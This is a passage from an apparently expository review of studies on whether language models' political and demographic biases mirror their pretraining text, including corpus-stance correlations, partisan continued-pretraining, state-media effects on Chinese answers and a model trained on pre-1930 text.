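The other models gave similar results, with social democrats near the top and nationalists at the bottom. Conservatives ranked above the parties to the left of the social democrats, so the order doesn't run steadily from left to right. Speeches in the European Parliament showed a similar pattern. For the same model, perplexity was 17.7 for the main centre-left group and 17.8 for the main centre-right group, but 21.0 for the Greens and 21.7 for members outside any group. Lerner and Yvon conclude that models favour the traditional parties over smaller ones. Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a small Eurosceptic group on the right, is one exception at 17.9.

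Perplexity is an attractive measure because pretraining reduces it directly, and it needs no answer options, judge or probe. But it reflects much more than viewpoint. A manifesto full of local place names is hard to predict even for a model trained on plenty of text with the same opinions, and routine parliamentary phrases are easy to predict whoever says them. Lerner and Yvon controlled for text length in the manifestos and national debates, because shorter texts are harder to predict per character. They also acknowledge that some of the texts may have been in the models' training data. A more direct test of opinion would compare sentences that differ only in the side they take, such as "taxes should rise" and "taxes should fall".

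The perplexities of base and post-trained models were almost perfectly correlated across the European party groups, at 0.97 or higher. Lerner and Yvon take this as a sign that political unfairness comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning barely affects it. The result is convincing for predicting party texts, but it doesn't carry over to stated opinions. Fine-tuning could completely change how a model answers a question about immigration while leaving nationalist manifestos just as hard to predict.

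### Errors that change direction between topics

*Machine Bias* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025) argues that models do not consistently resemble any social group, although the mirror hypothesis and most discussions of political bias lead people to expect that they will. In its experiments with survey questions, the models' answers to each question were far from the population's and varied very little. The direction of the error changed from topic to topic, apparently at random. The paper calls this pattern "machine bias" and concludes that models cannot replace people in opinion research.

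They contrast it with two other views. One is that models can represent the population, and the other is that they have a social bias, favouring the opinions of some groups over others. The difference between social bias and machine bias shows up only across several questions, as in these invented percentages of people or answers in favour:

| Proposal | Public | Graduates | Model with a bias toward graduates | Model with machine bias |
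|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher fuel taxes | 40% | 55% | 55% | 95% |
| Longer prison sentences | 60% | 45% | 45% | 90% |
| More religion in schools | 50% | 35% | 35% | 5% |

The model whose answers lean towards graduates' views errs in a consistent way, so a researcher who notices the pattern can predict its error on a fourth question from graduates' answers to that question, and could correct for it. The other model differs from the public in the same direction as graduates on fuel taxes and religion, but in the opposite direction on prison sentences, so its first three errors would not help predict the fourth. Its answers to each question are also nearly unanimous, whereas real graduates disagree with each other.

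Low variance also distinguishes machine bias from the nearly even answers of base models in corrected multiple-choice polls. But a strong preference for one option position could produce all the features of machine bias, because that position holds a different answer in each question.

Errors that look random when researchers compare a model with social groups may reflect patterns in its corpus. Ceron and colleagues found that most documents in the Pile that take a side support environmental protection but oppose free-market policies. There may be no social group with that combination of views, so a base model that reproduced it might seem to change sides between topics. The low variance is harder to reconcile with the mirror hypothesis, at least in its strong form, because a divided corpus should produce answers divided in about the same way.

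The machine bias hypothesis probably describes fine-tuned models better than base models. Lerner and Yvon list the work by Boelaert and colleagues among studies that tested only instruction-tuned models, but their list is not fully reliable, since it also includes Santurkar and colleagues, who did test base models. Results from free answers also support this hypothesis about fine-tuned models. When Grief-Albert and colleagues interviewed models, the base models gave more varied and more accurate answers than the post-trained models, whose answers were repetitive and far from those of the public.

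## Comparing stances in the corpus with stances in the model

The most direct test of the mirror hypothesis is to compare the stances of a corpus and a model on the same issues. A researcher finds the documents that discuss each issue and scores how strongly they support one side, then asks the model about the issue and scores its answers. If the model's opinions follow its corpus, it should most strongly favour the policies that the documents most strongly favour.

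Researchers usually summarize the comparison with the Pearson correlation, r, treating each issue as one data point. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. The comparison requires a public corpus, which rules out most commercial models.

### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

Xu and colleagues used a survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rules and the death penalty. Each question offers two positions, one of which matches the Court's ruling. Between 1,500 and 2,158 people answered each question.

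The researchers searched five public corpora for documents about each case, using two subject terms and the names of the parties. For *Baze v. Rees*, for example, they searched for "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". They kept only documents shorter than 4,000 words, which left between 57 and 2,005 documents per case in Dolma. Llama 3 70B then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the ruling) to 5 (strongly supportive), or marked it as unrelated. The researchers converted the average rating to a probability and used it as the measure of the corpus's stance.

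Eight models were asked each question 30 times, in three prompt formats and with the options in both orders. Changing the order should cancel out much of the position bias that affects multiple-choice polls. A model's stance was the share of its answers that agreed with the Court.

Two of the models, OLMo-Instruct and OLMo-SFT, were trained on Dolma. Their stances correlated with Dolma's at 0.63 and 0.57 respectively, so Dolma's stances account for 40% and 32% of the variation in the models' answers. With only 32 cases, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are wide, at roughly 0.36 to 0.80 and 0.28 to 0.77. Most of the eight models showed no significant correlation with the answers of the public, Democrats or Republicans.

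Xu and colleagues compared only the OLMo models with their actual training corpus. For five of the other models, they used the closest public substitutes or corpora the model may never have seen, and they had no information about GPT-4o's training data.

All eight models were also fine-tuned, whereas the mirror hypothesis concerns base models. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that post-training changes political leanings only slightly. They also found no significant correlation between OLMo's answers and its post-training data. But one post-training dataset had relevant documents for only 15 cases, and the other for only 10. With 10 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant, so the test could have missed even a fairly strong relationship.

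### Comparing two correlations

Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.53 with a corpus and at 0.48 with the opinions of Democrats. The model might really be closer to the corpus, or the difference might be due to chance. An ordinary test for comparing two correlations would be wrong here because it assumes they are independent, and both use the same model's answers to the same questions. If the model gives an odd answer to one question, both correlations change.

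Xu and colleagues therefore used the Williams test, which takes account of how strongly the corpus and the human group correlate with each other. In its standard form, it calculates

t = (r_mc − r_mh) √[(n − 1)(1 + r_ch)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r_mc + r_mh)²(1 − r_ch)³]

where K = 1 − r_mc² − r_mh² − r_ch² + 2 r_mc r_mh r_ch. The letters m, c and h stand for the model, the corpus and the human group, and n is the number of questions. (The paper prints r_mc instead of r_ch in the first square root, apparently by mistake.) With 32 questions, t has to exceed about 2.05 for a two-sided test to find a significant difference at the 5% level.

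The figures 0.53 and 0.48 are the actual results for Llama 3 70B, with RedPajama as the corpus. Both correlations are significant, but the difference between them is not. If RedPajama and the Democrats correlated at 0.3, for instance, t would be only 0.28. The result is therefore no evidence that Llama 3 70B follows its corpus more closely than it follows Democratic opinion. With the same assumed correlation of 0.3 between corpus and human group, a model that correlated at 0.63 with its corpus would have to correlate below about 0.27 with the group for the difference to be significant.

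T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the opinions of the whole public. This does not establish that T0 is an exception to the general pattern, because the Williams test found no significant difference between its correlation with the public and its correlations with Democrats or with any of the corpora. The test found only that T0 was closer to the public than to the Court's own votes. T0 could therefore be mirroring the public, its corpus or neither.

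The stances of GPT-4o and the two OLMo models were significantly closer to those in Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than to those of the human groups.

BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with any of the corpora that Xu and colleagues compared it with. They suggest that its training text in other languages contained a different mix of political views. This is possible, but they did not test BLOOMZ against its full corpus. They used OSCAR and the Pile as substitutes, while Ceron and colleagues name ROOTS as the training corpus of BLOOM, the model BLOOMZ is based on. A comparison with substitute corpora is weak evidence about the mirror hypothesis, whether or not it finds a correlation.

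### Eight policy issues

Ceron and colleagues ran a similar test on broader issues and included base models. They used 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. These applications are websites that help people find the party closest to their views. One statement says that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week. Agreement with it counts as support for expanding the welfare state, one of eight policy issues.

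The researchers wrote each statement in six ways, including a negated version and one with the opposite meaning. They combined these with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance on a statement is

S = (A − D)/(A + D)

where A is the number of answers that agree and D the number that disagree. A model that agrees three times out of four scores 0.5. The stance on a policy issue is a weighted average of the stances on its statements, with more weight for statements on which the model was more consistent. The corpus's stance uses the same formula as S, with supporting and opposing documents in place of answers.

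Across the pairs of models and datasets, the average correlation between stances in the corpus and stances in the model was 0.88. It was 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base model and its corpus, Dolma3, and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. For Pythia and the Pile it was 0.66, which is not statistically significant. An earlier version of the study, with OLMo 2, found an average of 0.87. In that version, the base models took the same side as the fine-tuned models on most issues but answered much less consistently, so their stances were closer to zero.

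*From Data to Model in Bias* also compared C4's lean on politically sensitive topics with models' responses, and concluded that bias in web corpora can carry over into what models write.

### How much eight data points can show

These correlations rest on only eight issues. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is 0.61 to 0.99 for OLMo 3's correlation of 0.92, and −0.08 to 0.93 for Pythia's 0.66. The data are therefore compatible with Pythia's stances matching its corpus as closely as OLMo 3's do, or being uncorrelated with it. The rise from 0.92 to 0.96 after fine-tuning is far too small to interpret.

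The choice of issues makes a high correlation easier to get. Four of the eight policies are left-leaning and four are right-leaning, and the corpora lean left overall. A model that leans uniformly left would support the left-leaning policies and oppose the right-leaning ones, as the documents mostly do. The table compares the Pile's stances, calculated from Ceron and colleagues' document counts, with those of a hypothetical model that leans left by the same amount on every issue.

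| Policy | Stance of the Pile | Stance of a uniformly left-leaning model |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Liberal society | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Restricting migration | −0.07 | −0.50 |
| Tougher law and order | −0.16 | −0.50 |
| Free-market policies | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| Budget cuts and less debt | −0.47 | −0.50 |

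These two columns correlate at 0.90, slightly above the average that Ceron and colleagues found for real models. Yet the hypothetical model does not distinguish between environmental protection, which the documents strongly support, and an open foreign policy, on which they are much more divided.

A stricter test would score all eight policies in the same political direction. The Pile's stances would then range from 0.07 on migration to 0.54 on the environment, and the correlation would be high only if the model leaned furthest left on the same issues as the documents.

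A shared lean to the left is still some evidence for the mirror hypothesis. A base model has had no fine-tuning, so the corpus is the obvious source of its lean. But the shared lean is evidence of one broad similarity rather than eight separate matches.

The Supreme Court results are less open to this objection. The Court issued both liberal and conservative rulings, and Democrats tended to support the liberal ones more. If OLMo had simply leaned left on every case, its answers should have correlated with those of Democrats as well as with Dolma, but the correlation with Democrats was not significant. OLMo's correlation with Dolma therefore probably reflects something more specific than a general left lean.

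### Whose corpus does the model match?

If a model mirrors its own corpus, it should match that corpus better than it matches others. Neither study could test this well because the corpora are so similar. The four pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied have an average pairwise correlation of 0.96, and the Pile and RefinedWeb correlate at 0.997.

This similarity limits how much a model's correlations with different corpora can vary. The OLMo 3 base model correlates at 0.92 with Dolma3, and Dolma3 correlates at 0.956 with RefinedWeb, so the model's correlation with RefinedWeb must be between 0.76 and 0.99. OLMo 3 would therefore correlate strongly with RefinedWeb even if its training data had included none of RefinedWeb's documents.

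Xu and colleagues found the same problem in practice. Every model except BLOOMZ and T0 correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, whichever corpus it had trained on. These three corpora also correlate strongly with one another, and less strongly with C4 and the Pile. The results fit the prediction that models trained on similar text give similar answers. They would also fit the explanation that similar fine-tuning gave all of these models similar opinions, which happened to resemble the web's.

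Ceron and colleagues say that their correlation does not establish causality. Testing whether the corpus causes the model's stances requires models trained on corpora that express different views, which usually means changing the training text.

### Matching the order but not the amount

Pearson correlation is unaffected by scale. Suppose a corpus has stances of 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2 on four issues, and a model has stances of 0.8, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.8. The correlation is 1, although the model is four times as one-sided as its corpus. On the first issue, 60% of the documents that take a side support the policy, while 90% of the model's answers do.

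Adding a constant to every stance also leaves the correlation unchanged. A model with stances of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 would correlate perfectly with the same corpus, even though it supports two policies that most of the documents oppose.

A high correlation can therefore support only the weaker reading of the mirror hypothesis. The stronger reading requires the proportions to match, and testing that requires a measure of distance, such as the average difference between the two sets of stances. In the first example, that difference is 0.45 out of a possible 2.

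Even a distance between the present corpus and model scores would be hard to interpret. Because Ceron and colleagues give more weight to statements that a model answers consistently, its score for an issue can be more extreme than its average answer. If a model has stances of 0.8 and −0.2 on two statements that favour the same policy, the plain average is 0.3, but the weighted score is 0.6. The corpus scores are not weighted this way. In Xu and colleagues' corpus scores, an average rating of 3 could mean that every document was neutral or that half were strongly in favour and half strongly against. A model that answered "for" half the time would match the average in both cases.

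### Language models as scorers

Both studies relied on language models to decide which side a document takes. Random mistakes are a fairly minor problem because they largely cancel out over hundreds of documents, and any that remain tend to lower the correlation. A bias that the scoring model shares with the models under test is more serious because it can raise the correlation.

If a scorer leans towards gun control, it may score ambiguous articles about guns as supporting it, making the corpus appear more favourable to gun control than it is. If the other models share this leaning, their stances would seem to match the corpus when they actually match the scorer's.

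This could have happened in the Supreme Court study, where Llama 3 70B was both the scorer and one of the eight models. It might partly explain why GPT-4o correlated with corpora that OpenAI may not have used, although similar training text is an equally good explanation. To check the scores, a research assistant rated 60 of the documents. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with Llama's, not far below the 0.76 between two people who rated the same 20 documents. The agreement on individual documents is reasonable, but the sample is too small to reveal a bias on particular cases.

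Some of the case scores look odd, possibly because the scale was reversed. In the two cases about access to President Trump's financial records, Dolma's documents averaged about 1.5 out of 5, which means strong opposition to the rulings. Yet about 85% of Democrats and 61% of the public agreed with those rulings, and the corpora lean left in other measurements. In the sample prompt for *McDonald v. Chicago*, the scorer has to rate support for letting state and local governments ban handguns, the opposite of what the Court decided. If some scores were reversed, the reported correlations could be very inaccurate, and probably too low.

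The retrieved documents may also be poor evidence of anyone's stance. The example Xu and colleagues give for the handgun case is a long article on Barack Obama's record on guns. It reports his support for various restrictions, gun owners' reactions and the failure of his proposals in Congress, but does not argue for or against a ban. The researchers found that leaving out a random fifth of the documents hardly changed the average scores, which shows that they had enough documents but does not show that the keywords found the right ones.

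Ceron and colleagues scored the documents with GPT-5.4 mini, which was not one of the models they tested. On 200 human-labelled documents, its precision averaged 0.78 across the eight issues and was lowest for law and order, at 0.69. The choice of classifier seems to have affected the results. In the earlier version of the study, which used a Llama model as the classifier, the pretraining corpora opposed an open foreign policy while the language models supported it. In later counts, 59% of the Pile documents that take a side support one.

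The earlier disagreement may also have had a simpler cause. Most of the foreign policy statements given to the models concerned the European Union, whereas the documents discussed the war in Ukraine, the Middle East, detention at Guantánamo and US trade. A corpus and a model can be scored on the same issue even when the documents and the questions cover quite different topics.

### Diseases and demographic groups

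Medical text allows a test that requires no political judgments. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the Pile mentions 89 diseases near words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups. They then tested the Pythia models and Mamba, another open family trained only on the Pile. They used ten templates to generate sentences such as "Diabetes patients are usually Hispanic in America", and ranked the groups for each disease by the probability a model assigned to the sentences that named them.

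For 15 of the diseases, the researchers also had official US figures. These are the results for diabetes, including a ranking by Llama 3 70B:

| Group | Mentions near diabetes in the Pile | Cases per 10,000 people | Rank in Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 129,358 | 860 | 2 |
| Black | 73,293 | 1,310 | 3 |
| Asian | 28,723 | 1,140 | 1 |
| Hispanic | 24,370 | 1,320 | 5 |
| Indigenous | 13,062 | 2,350 | 4 |

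Indigenous people have the highest rate of diabetes but the fewest mentions. White people were mentioned most often for 87 of the 89 diseases.

The models' rankings followed the corpus only loosely. Chen and colleagues describe the agreement on the top-ranked racial or ethnic group as "generally poor". The models ranked Pacific Islanders last, as in the Pile. But they ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, while in the Pile Indigenous people are second from last for 86 of the 89 diseases. For gender, larger models generally matched the corpus less well than smaller ones, and agreement was no better for diseases with more mentions. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that the models' rankings align with the corpus, which overstates these results.

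The rankings usually correlated more strongly with the Pile than with actual disease rates, especially for gender. The correlation with disease rates was near zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lack grounding in medical reality, but the comparison is not quite fair, because a sentence about who diabetes patients "usually" are is about how many patients each group has, whereas the official figures give the risk within each group. White Americans have the lowest rate in the table but are by far the largest group, so a model could correctly rank them first.

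Counting mentions of a group near a disease is also a crude way to measure the claims a corpus contains about that disease. The researchers could not separate "white" as a description of people from "white" in "white blood cells", because software that does this was too slow for the whole Pile. An article that names two groups to say that one rarely gets a disease also adds equally to the counts for both. Scoring a document's stance has its own problems, but it at least takes the document's claims into account.

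The models' preferences for particular words may be another reason for the mismatch. Llama 3 70B ranked Asian people first, Hispanic people last and women above men for all 15 diseases. Because this ranking never changes, it contains no information about any particular disease, just as a preference for the letter A contains no information about an opinion. Chen and colleagues might have found a closer relationship with the corpus if they had divided the probability of each sentence by the model's general tendency to use the group's name.

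*How does my language model understand clinical text?* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) came closer to measuring stance. It compared open models' outputs about disputed health claims with the documents in their pretraining corpora. An earlier version, *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), mentions the pairing of Covid with 5G as an example. A "non-negligible portion" of the documents supported disputed claims, which models could then repeat. Models also understood medical jargon better when it was more common in the corpora. This is good evidence that frequency affects what a model learns, but learning what an abbreviation means is different from taking a stance, and a model can learn about a claim without endorsing it.

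*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) compared associations between diseases and demographic groups in commonly used training text with the biases that earlier research had found in GPT-4. As with the Supreme Court cases, OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so any match could involve text the model never saw.

*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on healthcare text with models trained on general web text, and measured how a patient's demographic group affected the models' tendency to prescribe opioids. The models trained on healthcare text overprescribed for Indigenous and Middle Eastern or North African patients and underprescribed for elderly patients. The models trained on web text did not show this pattern. Both the corpus and the model's architecture affected the biases, which the paper describes as often unpredictable.

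## Changing the training text or the language of the question

A model's stances can match those of a corpus that did not cause them. The models that Xu and colleagues tested often matched corpora their developers may never have used. To determine whether training text causes a model's stances, a researcher can train two copies of the model on texts with opposing viewpoints and ask both the same questions. If everything else about the training is the same, any difference in the answers beyond chance must come from the text.

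Conservative and liberal websites differ in subject matter and style as well as viewpoint, and any of these differences could affect the answers of a model trained on their text. The best experiments therefore include a control, such as news on the same subjects from another source.

Researchers can train a model from scratch with the altered text mixed throughout the corpus, or they can take a finished base model and continue pretraining it on additional text. Training from scratch is closer to what happens when a developer changes a corpus, but it is so expensive that researchers usually do it with small models. Continued pretraining is much cheaper, but the new text comes last, and networks tend to lose some of what they learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting). Continued pretraining can therefore show that a kind of text changes a model's opinions, but it probably exaggerates how much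 the same text would change them if it were scattered through the original corpus.

A third method, which needs no training, is to ask a multilingual model the same question in two languages. The model probably relies more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, so changing the language is a rough way of switching between two parts of its corpus. This works even for commercial models whose training data is secret.

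### Partisan news and Reddit posts

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on each of six collections of text. RoBERTa fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Each collection was left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and came from either news outlets or Reddit. The collections excluded posts that a classifier flagged as hateful.

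The researchers measured the models' opinions with the political compass test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements. It gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and another model classified the reply as agreeing or disagreeing. RoBERTa filled the blank in "I ___ with this statement", and they compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "agree" and "oppose".

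Training on left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and training on right-leaning text generally moved them to the right. The largest reported shift came from training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts, which changed its social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. Feng and colleagues write that news had more influence on economic values, but these averages show the opposite.

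They also split the collections at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In most cases, the later text moved the models further from the political centre than the earlier text did. This fits the growing polarisation of American politics, although some right-leaning text from after 2017 made a model more left-wing on economics.

Training RoBERTa on more partisan text and for more passes did not push its scores to the extremes. Feng and colleagues found this reassuring because it suggests that a propagandist could not easily make a fanatical model this way. The mirror hypothesis also predicts this result. A left-leaning forum contains jokes, quotations from opponents and disagreements among its members, so a model that matched the forum perfectly would not take the left's side every time. But the researchers did not count the stances in their collections, so they could not test whether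 the models' answers were approaching the proportions in the text.

In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model trained on a news outlet's reporting would answer like the outlet's audience. They trained copies of BERT, another model that fills in missing words, on coronavirus articles from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio. Each set averaged 384 articles from the week before a Pew survey in spring 2020. They rewrote the survey questions as sentences with a blank, such as one about closing most businesses where the blank could be "necessary" or "unnecessary". They then compared each model's probabilities for the possible words with the survey answers of people who named its outlet as their main source of news.

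The correlation with the survey answers was 0.458, compared with 0.274 for BERT without the news articles. In a second test, on consumer confidence, the correlation was only 0.104. It was higher, at 0.376, for questions about how the country's economy had changed, but negative for questions about how people's own finances had changed. This makes sense because newspapers contain little information about individual readers' finances.

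The study by Chu and colleagues shows that the news changed the model's answers, but they emphasise that they did not measure causality, so it can't show that the news changed anyone's mind. It is less clear how much the outlets' viewpoints mattered. BERT's original training text predates the pandemic, so any reporting on the virus might have made its answers more realistic. It would be useful to check whether the Fox model predicts the answers of Fox viewers better than those of CNN viewers.

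### Scripted news in Chinese training text

Feng and Chu selected partisan text for their experiments. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues instead began with text already in a public corpus. Their six studies trace the effects of government-controlled news from that corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots.

They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping, China's leader. They then searched for long stretches of wording from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl.

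About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the search term. These higher figures are more relevant to questions about Chinese politics than the overall share.

There were about 41 times as many matching documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison is a little unfair, because it counts copies of the state's text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers searched for copies of Wikipedia text as well, the ratio fell to 12.

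Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The rest had spread elsewhere, so counting state media by web address, as Li and colleagues did, misses most of this text.

The second study looked for signs that commercial models had trained on the same material. The researchers selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state-coordinated articles, gave models the first ten words and checked whether they produced a close copy of the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The models had therefore probably seen these phrases in training, but a model can memorise a phrase without expressing the same opinion in its answers.

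The third study tested the effect on opinions. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a base model that had seen very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news;
- other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years;
- random CulturaX documents that did not match the state-coordinated articles.

The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents of additional pretraining, up to 64,000, and fine-tuned each copy on the same English instructions. They then asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a model with the same fine-tuning but no additional pretraining. If the additional pretraining had no effect, GPT-4o should pick the copy's answer as more favourable about half the time.

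After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons. Training on the other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on 64,000 random documents answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy. The model trained on unscripted news also answered no, but described the political system as a hybrid.

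This is good evidence that the scripted articles changed the model's stated opinions, and that the change did not come only from training on more Chinese text or more news about Chinese politics. Comparing the two kinds of news may understate the state's influence, because the government controlled both.

The size of the effect is harder to generalize to other models. Llama 2 had seen so little Chinese that a few thousand articles could make up much of its Chinese-language training text on politics in China, and the articles came at the end of its pretraining. The researchers also repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1. A win rate measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a model whose answers all became slightly more favourable would score 100%.

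### The same questions in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so their next two studies compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. If the Chinese text in a model's corpus contains more government messages, its Chinese answers should be more favorable to the government.

Nine research assistants judged pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. The researchers translated one answer in each pair so that the assistants couldn't tell which language the model had originally used. On questions about Chinese politics, the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is no different from chance.

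The researchers then tested four commercial models on similar questions, with language models as judges. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. For both companies, the larger model had the higher percentage. Several models' Chinese answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or the United Kingdom. The fifth study found the same lean toward China with questions that users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

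These results are consistent with state media influencing the models, but other explanations are possible. Chinese writers might be more favourable to their government than English-speaking writers even without any scripts. Companies might also fine-tune their models differently in the two languages. Another comparison suggests the developer can matter more than the language. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. This comparison doesn't show whether the difference came from DeepSeek's corpus or its fine-tuning.

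The sixth study compared 37 other countries. At least 70% of the speakers of each country's national language live in that country, so its media probably supply much of the text in that language about its politics. The researchers asked about each country's leaders and institutions in the national language and in English. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

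In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, their answers were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the national language. If the difference arose only because people everywhere write more kindly about their own country, the models should have been more favourable in the national language in free countries too.

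The result is still a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. Those with a less free press may also have less text online, and models may write worse in their languages. But the pattern did not appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so it isn't just that models are more positive in some languages. The pattern also held when they compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

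Waight and colleagues ran the Chinese and English audits in 2023 and 2024, on models that companies have since replaced. The article's companion website has new versions of the memorisation test, the language audit and the country comparison, using models that were current when the article appeared. Readers can explore the newer models' answers there, but the written summary gives figures only for the older models.

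### When the language makes little difference

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that changing the language of a question does not bring out the views of the people who speak that language. They collected 2,556 questions from two international surveys into a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA and put them to an Anthropic model that had been through preference training.

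In English, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the researchers translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the answers did not become most similar to those of people in Russia, China or Turkey. In Russian, for example, the model's answers were still closer to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of people in Russia.

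Naming a country in the question had a much larger effect, but the model's answers did not always match that country's survey responses. On a question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how someone from Russia would answer. In the survey, about 31% of Russians chose that answer.

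This result can be consistent with those for Chinese politics because the studies measured different things. Durmus and colleagues tested which country's people the model resembled most, while Waight and colleagues tested whether its answers moved in a particular direction. Suppose 20% of Americans and 80% of Chinese people agree with a statement, and a model agrees 25% of the time in English and 40% in Chinese. Switching to Chinese moves the model's answers 15 percentage points toward Chinese opinion, but they are still closer to American opinion.

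The topics differ too. Government scripts appear in a large share of Chinese text about political leaders, but probably in much less of the text about marriage or religion. Fine-tuning may also have hidden differences between languages, because most of the people who rated this model's answers were North Americans who wrote in English.

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), Weeber, Ceron and Padó found even smaller differences between answers in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They tested 15 fine-tuned models on the 239 political statements that Ceron and colleagues also used, and kept the six models that answered most consistently. Overall, the language had no significant effect on how far left or right the answers were. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian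 than in English.

Similar answers could mean that a model uses the same opinions in every language or that separate opinions happen to agree. To find out which, the researchers used DPO on statements from English party manifestos to push two of the models left or right. The models' answers moved in all five languages, with few differences between languages, so training in English had changed opinions in the others too.

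This makes the language of a question a poor way to isolate the influence of one part of a corpus, at least for closely related languages. If an English editorial also affects what a model says in Italian, the model may answer similarly in both languages because English, the largest part of most corpora, influences its answers in every language. Similar answers therefore don't show that the corpus has no influence.

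The results for Chinese fit this explanation. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news, the answers also became more favourable in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and somewhat smaller in Korean. These languages share tokens with simplified Chinese, as Western European languages do with one another. English, Spanish and French also have speakers in many countries, so no single government or public dominates the text written in those languages.

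### Models trained only on old text

A more drastic way to change a corpus is to leave out everything from the last century. Several groups have trained models from scratch on historical text, mostly to keep modern knowledge out of research on history or forecasting. The largest of these models is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930. If a base model's opinions mirror its corpus, Talkie's should be noticeably old-fashioned.

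*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) gave Talkie something close to an opinion poll, using 12 questions from long-running American surveys rewritten as unfinished sentences. For example, a 1936 question about whether a married woman should take a job if her husband can support her became a sentence that the model had to complete with a judgment and a reason. The 240 participants talked to either Talkie or GPT-5.5, then guessed how that model had completed some of the sentences.

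Before the conversation, participants in both groups thought people a century ago cared more about being kind and honest than people do today. Talking to Talkie lowered their rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Among those who talked to GPT-5.5, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Talkie's answers evidently gave people a less flattering picture of the past, as one would expect from its corpus. But the participants knew they were talking to a model trained on old text, and many asked it about subjects on which they probably expected to be shocked, such as the rights of women and minorities.

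The experiment measured the participants' opinions rather than the model's opinion distribution. The researchers sampled many answers to each question but chose one for the guessing game, favouring the most common position among the clear and coherent answers. Comparing all the samples with the original polls would test the mirror hypothesis more directly.

Even then, a mismatch would be hard to interpret, because the surveys began in 1936, after Talkie's training text ends. Yakura and colleagues also point out that old texts over-represent literate people with connections to institutions.

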